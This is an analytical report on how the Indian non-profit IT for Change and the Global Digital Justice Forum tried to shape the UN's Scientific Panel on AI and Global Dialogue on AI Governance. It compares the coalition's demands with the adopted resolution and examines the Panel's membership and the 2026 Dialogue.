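# IT for Change on the UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

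## IT for Change and the UN's plan for an AI panel and dialogue

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The Panel's 40 experts serve in their personal capacity and report once a year on what existing research shows about the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They present the report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others, such as companies, researchers and civil society groups, discuss how to govern AI.

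Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue makes rules. In resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Panel for policy-relevant reports that do not prescribe policy, and it excluded military AI from both bodies' remit. *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups, explains that the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and that its outputs are not binding.

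IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in India, has been trying to influence the UN's plans for AI since before the panel or the dialogue existed. It says it approaches AI from the standpoint of the Global South, a common name for developing countries (some related texts say "Global Majority"). Its central complaint is that a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, own what anyone would need to build AI, and the rest of the world depends on them. A panel that reviews research and a meeting that ends in a summary look like weak tools against this concentration of ownership, so the organisation cares a lot about how the two bodies work and who sits on them.

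### The organisation and its coalition

IT for Change was founded in 2000 and is based in Bengaluru. It works on education, gender, governance, internet policy and community informatics (the use of information technology by local communities). It has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets non-governmental organisations attend UN meetings and submit statements. It considers most mainstream thinking about technology and development either utopian about the technology or fundamentalist about the market, and often both.

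Anita Gurumurthy is a founding member of IT for Change and its executive director. Loughborough University's profile *Anita Gurumurthy* lists her among the advisers to a ten-member group that supports the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism, a scheme for using science and technology for development. IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective* records that the organisation published essays on AI in farming, finance, education and ports in 2019, and that Gurumurthy gave the keynote at a leading academic conference on AI ethics in 2020, on who owns data.

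Much of what IT for Change has told the UN about AI was said in the name of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of development organisations, digital rights networks, trade unions, feminist groups and groups that monitor corporations. The Forum's 2023 *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact* lists fifteen members, including Oxfam International, the union federation Public Services International and Third World Network. The Forum is only roughly a coalition of the Global South, since several members work from Europe, such as the Transnational Institute in Amsterdam. According to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, the Forum exists to help Southern organisations and their Northern allies build a common agenda for the UN's digital talks, above all the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information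 Society (WSIS), the UN's summit of 2003 and 2005 on the internet and development.

IT for Change is also the Forum's secretariat. Its staff repeatedly spoke for the coalition in the UN talks of 2023 and 2024, as the list of statements in IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum* shows, and they often spoke for both at once. Nandini Chami, the deputy director, spoke for both at a UN consultation in June 2025 (IT for Change and Global Digital Justice Forum, 2025). This makes it hard to tell whose idea a given sentence was. A Forum text very probably reflects IT for Change's thinking, but it also has to suit the unions and the aid agencies. A text that IT for Change signs alone commits nobody else, so it tends to be a better guide to its own views.

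### From the advisory body to the survey of 2025

The High-level Advisory Body on AI developed the plan for a panel and a dialogue. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN page *Governing AI for Humanity Final Report Cover*. They came from governments, companies and civil society.

Their interim report appeared that December. It set out the work that should be done internationally, from regularly assessing the state of AI to "developing binding accountability norms", as the United Nations summarised it. IT for Change responded in March 2024 and called the proposal to strengthen international governance an important starting point. The advisers then invited the organisation to some of the expert sessions they held between March and June.

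The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. Its best-known finding comes from a count of which states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven states had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, while every state in the Western group had joined at least one. The count is a rough measure because it leaves out regional initiatives and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and because signing a declaration doesn't necessarily bring influence over it. But these limits can't easily explain so large a gap, and it gave supporters of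 a UN forum their simplest argument, that most states had no other forum to join.

The advisers recommended an independent scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on areas where AI could serve development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. They also recommended a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. They compared this arrangement to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientific assessments inform the UN's climate conferences. The advisory body had industry members, yet it wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified". Neither recommendation would compel companies to do anything, and states would share reports of serious AI incidents "voluntarily". Neither the panel's nor the dialogue's tasks included the binding norms of the interim report.

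By then governments had almost finished negotiating the agreement that would take up both ideas. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on reforming international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact they promised to establish a panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to start a dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process*.

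The Forum had followed the Compact talks from early 2023, and during them it asked governments to reject what it called the "equal footing" model, in which companies, civil society and states take part in digital policymaking as peers. The Forum argued that this model gives firms a seat from which to defend their profits against the public interest, and that the result is Big Tech governing itself. It wanted governments to decide, with people at the margins of society having a real say in those decisions. But "stakeholders" in UN usage covers both companies and campaigners, so a rule that opens a meeting to the Forum's members will normally open it to Google as well, unless the rule distinguishes between them.

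Others took the opposite position. In the summer of 2024, a group of technologists warned the UN in an open letter that the draft Compact might centralise internet governance further and harm economies and societies. The Forum wrote a reply. Both groups object to central control of the internet, but the letter's signatories worried about control by governments, while the Forum's earlier submission to the Compact talks describes an internet that private platforms have already enclosed. On that view, only public authority could open it up again.

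The Compact left open how the two bodies would work: how large the Panel should be, who would choose its members, who would pay, how often the Dialogue would meet and what it would produce. To settle these working rules, which the UN calls "modalities", the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators to run the consultations and draft the text. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* was brisk. The first consultation was on 17 January 2025, and a survey for organisations ran from 1 to 21 February. The co-facilitators issued their first papers on 28 February, which gave them a week to consider the last responses, and a full draft on 19 March. Four revisions followed before the Assembly adopted the resolution in August.

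### The case against a few owners

IT for Change came to that survey with a view it had already worked out. In September 2023, a month before the advisory body began work, the office of the UN's technology envoy called for papers to prepare for the body's first meeting. IT for Change responded with *Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens* (Gurumurthy and Bharthur, 2023). "Political economy" here means asking who owns a technology, who profits from it and who writes its rules.

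The paper built on a roundtable that IT for Change and the Transnational Institute had held in Amsterdam that June, when the public was debating whether to halt AI development. IT for Change's *Roundtable on Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens* calls the demand for a pause a "reactionary clamor" and argues that making AI design more inclusive is not enough either, because each response leaves intact the global system that decides who gets to produce knowledge and who lives off it. The Forum's submission of the same year similarly criticises "long-termism", by which it means focusing on the distant dangers of AI and neglecting the harm that people suffer now.

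IT for Change made the argument most fully in its input to the Pact for the Future, written before states adopted the Pact. It begins by arguing that data is now a critical asset in world trade, but that only a handful of corporations, mainly from the United States and China, have the infrastructure and institutions to make it valuable. Under what it calls a "finders-keepers" logic, these corporations take publicly available data for free and then enclose it, so that others cannot use it for public purposes. In a June 2024 brief for the think tanks that advise the G20, IT for Change extended the point to computing power, arguing that large AI models need high-performance chips and that a few big technology firms dominate the markets for chips and for the cloud services through which most people rent them.

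This leads to dependence. Rich countries have pressed for rules that let data flow freely across borders. Under such rules, poorer countries give up any claim to the data their people produce, and they lack the means to use it themselves. They end up relying on foreign firms for both the infrastructure and the services that run on it. Some trade agreements also forbid governments to demand access to a company's source code, so a country that depends on a foreign system may not be able to inspect it. IT for Change describes "loops of dependency", in which each round leaves the country less able to get out.

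Most AI regulation is "risk-based", which means that lawmakers rank uses of AI by potential harm and put the strictest duties on the most dangerous. IT for Change argues that this approach does not adequately protect human rights. For example, a foreign company might train an AI farming adviser on a poor country's soil and harvest records, then sell the service back to its farmers. A regulator could test the product for accuracy, safety and bias and find nothing wrong. The country would still have no share of the revenue, no say in the design and no prospect of building a rival. By IT for Change's argument, this exclusion is the injury, and a regulator who looks only for harmful uses will miss it.

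In its input, IT for Change asks for compulsory assessments of risks to human rights and to peace, both before and after a system goes into use. It wants these assessments to be part of a binding international framework that also deals with distribution, through shared revenue where companies profit from public data, exceptions to intellectual property rules where the public interest requires them, and public money for digital infrastructure in developing countries. It also asks for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which the two new bodies cannot address.

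The claim about concentration is the strongest part of the argument, and the UN's own advisers agreed that AI development "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale". The claim about dependence has less support. The input gives no figures for it and treats developing countries as if they were all in the same position, though India and Malawi, for example, are not. The conclusion about governance also has a gap. Risk rules leave ownership untouched, but this doesn't prove that a binding global agreement is the remedy, since competition law, taxes and public investment at home might address part of the problem, and IT for Change and the Forum want most of those as well. A binding agreement would also need the consent of the United States and China, where most of the companies are. IT for Change's input acknowledges this difficulty, describing the two countries' rise as digital powers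 as a geopolitical "logjam", but doesn't say how to break it.

The reasoning has nonetheless stayed much the same. In May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a ground norm for AI. Under this principle from environmental law, all states share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem, or can do more about it, owe more. When the UN's survey opened in February 2025, IT for Change and four other Forum members started their joint answer from the same premise, that AI cannot be separated from existing structures of power. The survey asked about modalities rather than who should own AI, so they had to turn a theory of economic power into proposals about seats, funding and reports.

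## The rules of the two bodies: what was asked for and what was adopted

Five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum answered the UN's survey together in February 2025: IT for Change, APC, Global Partners Digital, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, and Media Monitoring Africa. They worked from a draft that people from about 15 countries had compiled at a meeting in Johannesburg. IT for Change published their answer under the Forum's name, but it represents only those five members.

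IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey* proposes a Panel that would recommend policy as well as collect evidence. The Panel would study AI's effects on human rights, the economy, politics and the environment, its harm to particular groups such as Indigenous people, and the gaps between regions in resources and technology. It would also help to develop a single global approach, in the public interest, to risk assessment, standards, policy and regulation. Its work would include security and warfare.

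The five also wanted to keep "industry-backed" people off the Panel, though its members could still consult companies. They asked for an independent committee to choose the members, one co-chair from the Global South, and representatives from UN agencies. They wanted donors to have no influence over the Panel's mandate, agenda or decisions, but they also asked for enough money for people from poorer regions to take part equally.

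These demands follow from the argument about ownership. If a few companies own most of what it takes to build AI, they also employ many of the people who understand it best, and a panel chosen for technical skill alone will tend to be filled with those people. Under the coalition's rules, the Panel could question them without letting them help write the report. It is hard to decide who counts as "industry-backed", which IT for Change's summary doesn't define. The term could mean a company's employee or a professor whose laboratory has a corporate grant.

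For the Dialogue, the five asked the UN to use existing meetings. They named the WSIS process, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that is open to anyone), and talks on labour, human rights and the environment.

### How the text changed

The co-facilitators published their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), on 28 February. Parts of it already resembled the submission. A selection committee would oversee open nominations to the Panel, and the Dialogue would meet alongside existing UN conferences. The Panel could also, on its own initiative, issue early warnings about new technology and start "targeted research on capacity-building gaps".

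The full draft that the co-facilitators issued on 19 March no longer included the selection committee or the power to start research. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reproduced the draft paragraph by paragraph in its comments (ICC, 2025). The draft divided the Panel into two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would pick the research areas and oversee everything the Panel produced. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups, which would "contribute" to the experts' work.

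The meaning of "contribute" was unclear. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), dated 4 April, seven organisations and three researchers objected that the elected committee might neutralise the experts' findings.

The next draft, of 15 May, had a single body of 40 members. An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would choose them, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. The Secretary-General would appoint half of the committee. States would nominate the other half and elect them in a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. This draft came closest to the coalition's demand for independent selection, although governments would still have had a large say.

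On 4 June, twenty days after the appointment committee was proposed, the co-facilitators issued another version that dropped both the committee and the Plenary on AI. Under this version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend a closed list of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also notes a new condition, that the Panel's report must be "non-prescriptive".

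The same draft weakened the rule on disclosing conflicts of interest. In March the co-facilitators had written that all candidates "shall" disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence. ICC welcomed this, and the April letter called for the duty to continue after appointment. The June text extends disclosure to sitting members but only "encourages" candidates to disclose their interests.

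Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the June draft "a clear regression", mainly because governments had taken back control of appointments and left less room for everyone else. The article also reported that the G77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, could not support the draft because they wanted member states to come first in AI governance and more help for developing countries in writing their own AI laws. So governments of the South and civil society groups that speak for the South wanted different changes to the text.

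A week later, on 24 June, the United Nations published a draft that "requires" disclosure. The draft also barred UN employees from the Panel, made donations public, and added a passage on building developing countries' skills and capacity in high-performance computing. The draft of 17 July introduced a limit of two members with the same affiliation. The UN's public timetable ends with that draft, but a fifth revision, dated 1 August, appears alongside the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote later in August.

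### Demand and result

The table sets the coalition's main demands beside the resolution.

| Subject | What the five members asked for | What the Assembly adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An independent committee chooses the Panel | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them |
| Industry | No industry-backed members | Candidates and members must disclose conflicts of interest; no more than two may share an affiliation |
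| Funding | Donors have no influence on mandate, agenda or decisions | Voluntary contributions, including from companies, which the UN makes public |
| Co-chairs | One from the Global South | One from a developing country and one from a developed country |
| UN agencies | Representatives on the Panel | No UN employees on the Panel |
| Output | Policy recommendations and a role in standards | "Non-prescriptive" reports on existing research |
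| Security and warfare | Part of the Panel's work | Military AI is outside both bodies' remit |
| Setting of the Dialogue | Within or beside existing forums | Beside existing UN meetings |

The coalition lost most clearly on industry. Company employees can sit on the Panel, even two from the same company, provided they disclose the connection. The resolution has no rules for what follows disclosure, such as whether members must stay out of discussions that affect their employer. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Global Partners Digital had asked in *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (2025) for the disclosures to be published, but the resolution doesn't require this. In its *EU Statement* (2026), delivered to the Panel's co-chairs that June, the European Union asked how they managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members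 had ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

The coalition did a little better on funding. Anyone can now see who has donated, but this only exposes influence after the fact, and the five had wanted funding arrangements that would prevent it. The two bodies will probably need donors because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources". In their own survey response, ECNL and Global Partners Digital had proposed letting companies pay into a trust fund for independent experts nominated by the private sector, but not fund individual members directly.

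The ban on UN employees is the opposite of what the coalition wanted. But it may serve one of the coalition's aims by making the Panel more independent, because officials from UN agencies answer to organisations that run AI programmes and depend on governments for money. The agencies still have a role, since the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to draw on them for the secretariat.

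Global Partners Digital warned that the military exclusion could also remove "dual-use" systems, those with both civilian and military uses, from the discussion. One example is a facial recognition system that both an army and a city police force buy. The resolution doesn't specify how to treat such a system.

The rules for the Dialogue came closest to what the coalition had asked for. The first session was to run beside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in Geneva in 2026, and the second beside a UN forum on science and technology in New York in 2027. The coalition's five members had wanted the Dialogue to use existing meetings, and it would, but not the ones they had named, which were the IGF and meetings on labour and human rights.

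The size of the Panel caused less argument. ECNL and Global Partners Digital thought it should have 50 to 100 members. ICC liked the small Expert Committee of the March draft because it could keep up with a fast-moving technology. The Assembly chose 40 members, which is between the two.

None of these matches shows that IT for Change or its partners influenced the text. Other groups had asked for the same things. In a submission dated January, the IGF Policy Network on AI (2025), a group under the UN's internet forum, proposed an independent selection committee and a Dialogue within existing UN forums. The digital rights organisation Access Now (2025) also asked for an independent nomination committee. The co-facilitators described their February outline as a digest of their consultations with member states on 17 January and 19 February. They mentioned a separate consultation with other groups,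 but not the survey.

Another reason the Southern co-chair is weak evidence of influence is that the UN routinely pairs a developing country with a developed one, and the talks themselves had co-facilitators from Costa Rica and Spain. The clearest sign of effective pressure points to governments, since the passage on computing capacity appeared shortly after the G77 and China had refused to back the June draft. The timing doesn't prove that their refusal led to the passage, but a bloc of states can hold up a resolution, unlike a coalition of campaigners.

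### The case for a narrower design

Industry groups wanted a more limited role for the Panel than IT for Change did, and they wanted people from industry on it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which represents internet, computing and telecommunications companies, argued that the Panel must include companies because they hold much of the expertise on AI, and that states and other participants should have an equal chance to take part. It also wanted the Panel to "promote" scientific "understanding" rather than "provide" "assessments", and to build on existing research to avoid duplicating the work of bodies such as the OECD.

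The adopted resolution refers to promoting scientific understanding and to existing research. States had already used the words "promote scientific understanding" in the Global Digital Compact, so it would be as rash to credit CCIA with this language as to credit the coalition with the co-chairs. The Assembly did not adopt CCIA's most commercial suggestion. The March draft had asked the Dialogue to "foster interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules should work together, and CCIA wanted to add that the purpose was "to facilitate cross-border access to AI services". IT for Change thinks that poorer countries already rely too heavily on foreign AI services, so in its view the addition would have written that problem into the Dialogue's mandate.

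Like the companies, Access Now wanted a narrow mandate, though it has no commercial stake in the matter. It told the UN that the Panel should concentrate on collecting evidence and avoid policy recommendations, and it quoted an EU statement to the same effect. The reasoning is that research can show whether an AI system makes more mistakes with one group of people than with another, but whether to ban the system also depends on what a society values. An expert who answers the second kind of question gives governments a reason to treat the whole report as politics.

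Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, wanted reports that were scientifically credible and that governments would use. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, they proposed that 15 to 20 experts draft the annual report and a council of 40 member states approve it. They expected governments that had approved a report to publicise it and act on it. A state that disagreed could add a footnote, but the council would need a two-thirds majority to change the text. The three scholars chose a two-thirds majority over the consensus that the UN's climate panel requires because AI changes too quickly for a slow approval process.

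On industry, however, the Oxford plan is much closer to IT for Change's position than to CCIA's. It would exclude from the main committee anyone who works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting fees from one, though former employees could serve. Each of four working groups could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. A separate industry council would advise the committee, because companies know things about AI's capabilities and risks that nobody else does. The plan offers a workable version of the rule that the coalition left vague, and it shows that a panel can have a modest mandate without having companies' employees among its lead authors.

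The Assembly combined the two ideas differently. It gave states no vote on the Panel's text, so its version protects the experts from governments better than the Oxford plan would have, but protects them less from companies.

The strongest reason to doubt the narrow mandate is that it lets the Panel summarise only "existing research". The EU pointed out in June 2026 that data on AI's effects is scarcer in developing countries, so even a fair summary will have more to report about rich countries. The February outline would have let the Panel start research on some of these gaps. ICC wanted the text to rule out new research explicitly, and on this point the final wording suits business better than it suits IT for Change. Still, 40 part-time experts with no dedicated UN budget could hardly have filled the gaps themselves, and they remain free to report where evidence is missing.

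### The warning about delay

IT for Change's summary of the submission ends with a warning that governments must not use the Panel and the Dialogue as "superficial advisory bodies to delay, dilute, or sideline" the regulation that AI needs. For example, if a parliament were considering a law on the use of AI in hiring, a company that opposed it could urge legislators to wait for the Panel's next report, then for the Dialogue to discuss it, then for governments to agree on a common approach. Each request would sound reasonable, but together they could take years. The five members therefore asked for compliance mechanisms that would turn recommendations into enforceable rules.

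The Assembly created no such mechanism and didn't ask states to hold off legislating. A government that wants to delay legislation can therefore use the resolution as a talking point, but not as a legal excuse. Whether governments will use it that way depends on politics and can't be predicted from the rules.

The drafts show that governments repeatedly changed their minds about how much the Dialogue should lead to. In May, the text provided for a declaration on AI governance that the General Assembly would adopt. In early June this was reduced to a chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact, and by late June it had become a separate resolution. The United Nations draft of 17 July went back to a declaration, which governments would negotiate and others could endorse. In the adopted version, the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings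 on priority areas". None of these documents would have bound a company, but a negotiated declaration would at least have stated publicly what governments had agreed.

IT for Change's allies were divided over whether that was worth having. The joint letter of 4 April argued that the Dialogue should not become a place for governments to regulate AI through negotiated texts, since other parts of the UN were already working on regulation. Its signatories wanted the Dialogue to feed into the IGF, where governments have no special status. APC, Derechos Digitales and Global Partners Digital signed the letter, although they had joined in the February warning about superficial advisory bodies. ICC also preferred non-binding outcomes, so that participants could compare experience "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text".

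Neither IT for Change nor Media Monitoring Africa signed the letter. There could be many reasons for this, including a short deadline. But the letter defends the open, multistakeholder model of the past 20 years, while the Forum had asked governments to reject the "equal footing" version of that model. IT for Change also wants a binding international framework for AI, which governments would have to negotiate.

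## Who is represented on the Panel and at the Dialogue

People who want the Global South represented on a body like the Panel can mean different things. They may mean nationality, so that an Ethiopian member counts as representing Africa. They may mean where members work and who pays them, because a university in Uganda and one in New Jersey have different budgets and probably different ideas of what is worth studying. Or they may care mostly about whether the people AI harms and the industry's critics are heard.

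In a February 2025 survey response, which IT for Change published, five members of the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed a fixed number of seats for each region of the world and a bar on industry-backed people joining the Panel. In May 2026 the Forum asked for a publicly funded network of AI research centres to build up the South's capabilities. The network would also give the UN more Southern institutions to recruit from. The Forum named groups it thought the debate leaves out, including communities harmed by the production of AI and movements that oppose Big Tech's control over food, health or work.

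### Ten seats for each region

The five members wanted ten experts from each of the UN's five regional groups, for a Panel of 50. The three groups made up mostly of developing countries (Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean) would have held 30 seats, or 60%.

That is a comfortable majority, but smaller than these regions' share of the UN. The UN's *Regional groups of Member States* lists 141 of the 193 member states in these regions, or 73%. Allocating seats in proportion to states would have given them about 37 of the 50. An equal quota favours groups with fewer states: Eastern Europe, with 23, would have had as many experts as Africa, with 54. The request was therefore moderate for a coalition that wants to shift power to the South.

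The regional groups are also a crude proxy for the Global South. The Asia-Pacific group includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The UN could have filled all ten Asia-Pacific seats from rich countries and still met the quota. Türkiye counts as Western in UN elections, and Moldova is in the Eastern European group.

### The appointment

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. He then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names.

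The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN record of the meeting, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and its delegate argued that the Panel and the Dialogue both went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The news agency AP reported that she also complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The coalition had not wanted UN officials to control the selection either, but it proposed an independent committee instead, while the United States objected to the UN governing AI at all.

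Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, who is a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine's delegate said that his links to the state-owned bank and other Russian institutions raised a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could accept or reject him only together with the other 39 members.

Most Southern governments that spoke were content. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and Mexico praised the list's balance of regions and levels of technological development. But 72 states didn't vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece by a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency, reports that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction. That is possible,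 but absence alone is poor evidence of what a government thinks. Small delegations also miss votes because they have too few people, and a state two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote.

### The 40 members

IT for Change appears to have published no comment on the people the Assembly appointed, but the coalition's 2025 criteria offer a way to judge the list. The table groups the members by the nationality given in the UN's *Panel Members* and counts the United States, Israel and Türkiye with the Western group, as the UN does in elections.

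| Regional group | UN member states | Coalition's quota, of 50 | Actual members, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 (28%) | 10 (20%) | 8 (20%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 (28%) | 10 (20%) | 10 (25%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 (17%) | 10 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 (12%) | 10 (20%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 (15%) | 10 (20%) | 15 (37.5%) |

The three mostly developing regions have 22 of the 40 members, or 55%, close to the 60% the coalition wanted. Africa got exactly its share under the quota, Latin America and the Caribbean got half of theirs, and the Western group got almost double its share. Excluding Japan, South Korea and Singapore leaves 19 members from the three regions. Two of those are Chinese, and IT for Change regards China as one of the two countries where digital power has concentrated, so by its own analysis the number is closer to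 17.

Six of the 22 work at universities in Europe or North America. Four of the six are African: Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria holds a research chair in Canada. The other two, Hoda Heidari of Iran and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, teach in the United States.

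Ten of the 22 clearly work for institutions in their own region, but five of those are in China, Japan, South Korea or Singapore. The other five are at universities in Brazil, Chile, India, South Africa and Uganda. Three more members have ties both inside and outside their region, such as the co-chair Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. For the last three, the UN names either no employer or no country of work. So between five and eleven members work for institutions in developing countries other than China, depending on how one counts these six.

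By contrast, none of the 18 members from Eastern Europe and the Western group lists a post in Africa, Latin America or the Asia-Pacific region. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, but it does not limit how many can work for employers from one country. Only two members are American, yet ten of the others hold posts at American universities or companies.

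IT for Change worries about some of those companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written in June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Tony Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. The UN describes them as working at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Neznamov is at Sberbank, Román Orús of Spain is chief scientist of a computing company he co-founded, and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs a company called CoastGIS. A few of the academics have founded companies too. The coalition's ban would surely have excluded the four at the American firms, and perhaps several of the others, depending on what "industry-backed" meant.

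Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, one of the four, shows how the coalition's criteria can conflict. He is Ethiopian and leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, where he develops AI tools with governments, non-profits and universities. He counts towards Africa's share by nationality and, unlike half the African members, he works in Africa. But his employer is one of the few companies whose power the coalition wants the Panel to examine. Under the coalition's rules, the UN would have turned him down and could have given the seat to an African professor at Princeton, who may know less about how people use AI in Nairobi.

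The *Envoy* essay argues that this kind of inclusion depends on individuals moving abroad, while institutions in their home countries stay weak. It claims that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or have a second, Northern nationality. The UN's list isn't enough to confirm this, because it gives only one nationality per member (Orji, for instance, is also Canadian). Roughly half of the members are from the North according to that list.

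The argument about institutions doesn't depend on the higher figure, though it can be overstated. Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso and kept his link to it, so a post in Luxembourg needn't mean that a scientist has lost touch with home. Excluding emigrants would also penalise people for leaving universities that couldn't fund their research. Where members work still matters for the Panel's reports, because researchers' grants, data and colleagues shape which questions they study, and the Panel can only summarise existing research.

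The Panel includes the children's rights scholar Sonia Livingstone, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Ressa, but most members are computer scientists. The UN describes none of the 40 as speaking for workers, farmers or Indigenous peoples. This follows from the selection criteria, which put outstanding expertise in AI and related fields first. That may be reasonable for a scientific panel, provided it finds another way to learn what affected communities know.

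The Panel might represent the South in part by studying the right questions. Danish (2026) welcomes the Panel in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. He wants the Panel to calculate how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, find out who bears the burdens of AI and who gets the benefits, and check whether the many forums that discuss AI consider Southern priorities fairly. He doesn't ask for different members. A Panel with few members based in the South could do all of this if it chose to and if the research existed.

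### Getting to Geneva and getting the floor

The Dialogue has no fixed membership, and every UN member state can attend. Travel costs, visa requirements and the length of the speakers' list keep people out.

In its May 2026 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed remedies for most of this. It asked for money and practical help so that underrepresented communities could attend in person, with the IGF's trust fund as a model. It wanted participants from outside government to have at least half of the speaking time, in sessions where they and governments could reply to one another during the discussion. It also proposed that a civil society representative liaise with the Co-Chairs and help draft their summary, the non-binding report on each Dialogue. The summary would record both agreements and disagreements under each theme, so that it would not omit views that challenge the dominant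 ones.

The request for half the time is in tension with the Forum's earlier rejection of the "equal footing" model, because companies could use that half too. The submission warns against letting powerful voices drown out the rest and asks for special attention to marginalised groups, but it doesn't propose a limit on companies' share of that half.

The Dialogue met for only two days, 6 and 7 July 2026, so time was short in any case. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. If each country's delegation had spoken once in plenary for three minutes, governments alone would have needed more than eight hours. Dividing eight hours among 1,000 organisations would give each less than half a minute.

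Other counts differ. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Co-Chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries right after the meeting, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states. The counts might differ because some were early or included online participants or registrations. By any of these counts, far more states took part than had joined the main AI initiatives outside the UN. The totals don't show how many participants came from the communities on the Forum's list.

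Five civil society coalitions, including the Forum, published a joint assessment of the meeting on 31 July, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They thanked the Co-Chairs and called the meeting an important start, but wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples were among those underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly.

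Their procedural requests suggest what had gone wrong. They want the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. They want organisers to tell speakers clearly when they are on the list, and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks beforehand. They want civil society to get a proper share of the plenary speaking roles that the UN gives to people from developing countries. They also asked for ways to contribute for people who couldn't attend, or who attended but never got to speak. The report doesn't include the number of people who missed out on a visa or a speaking slot, so it is hard to judge how common these problems were.

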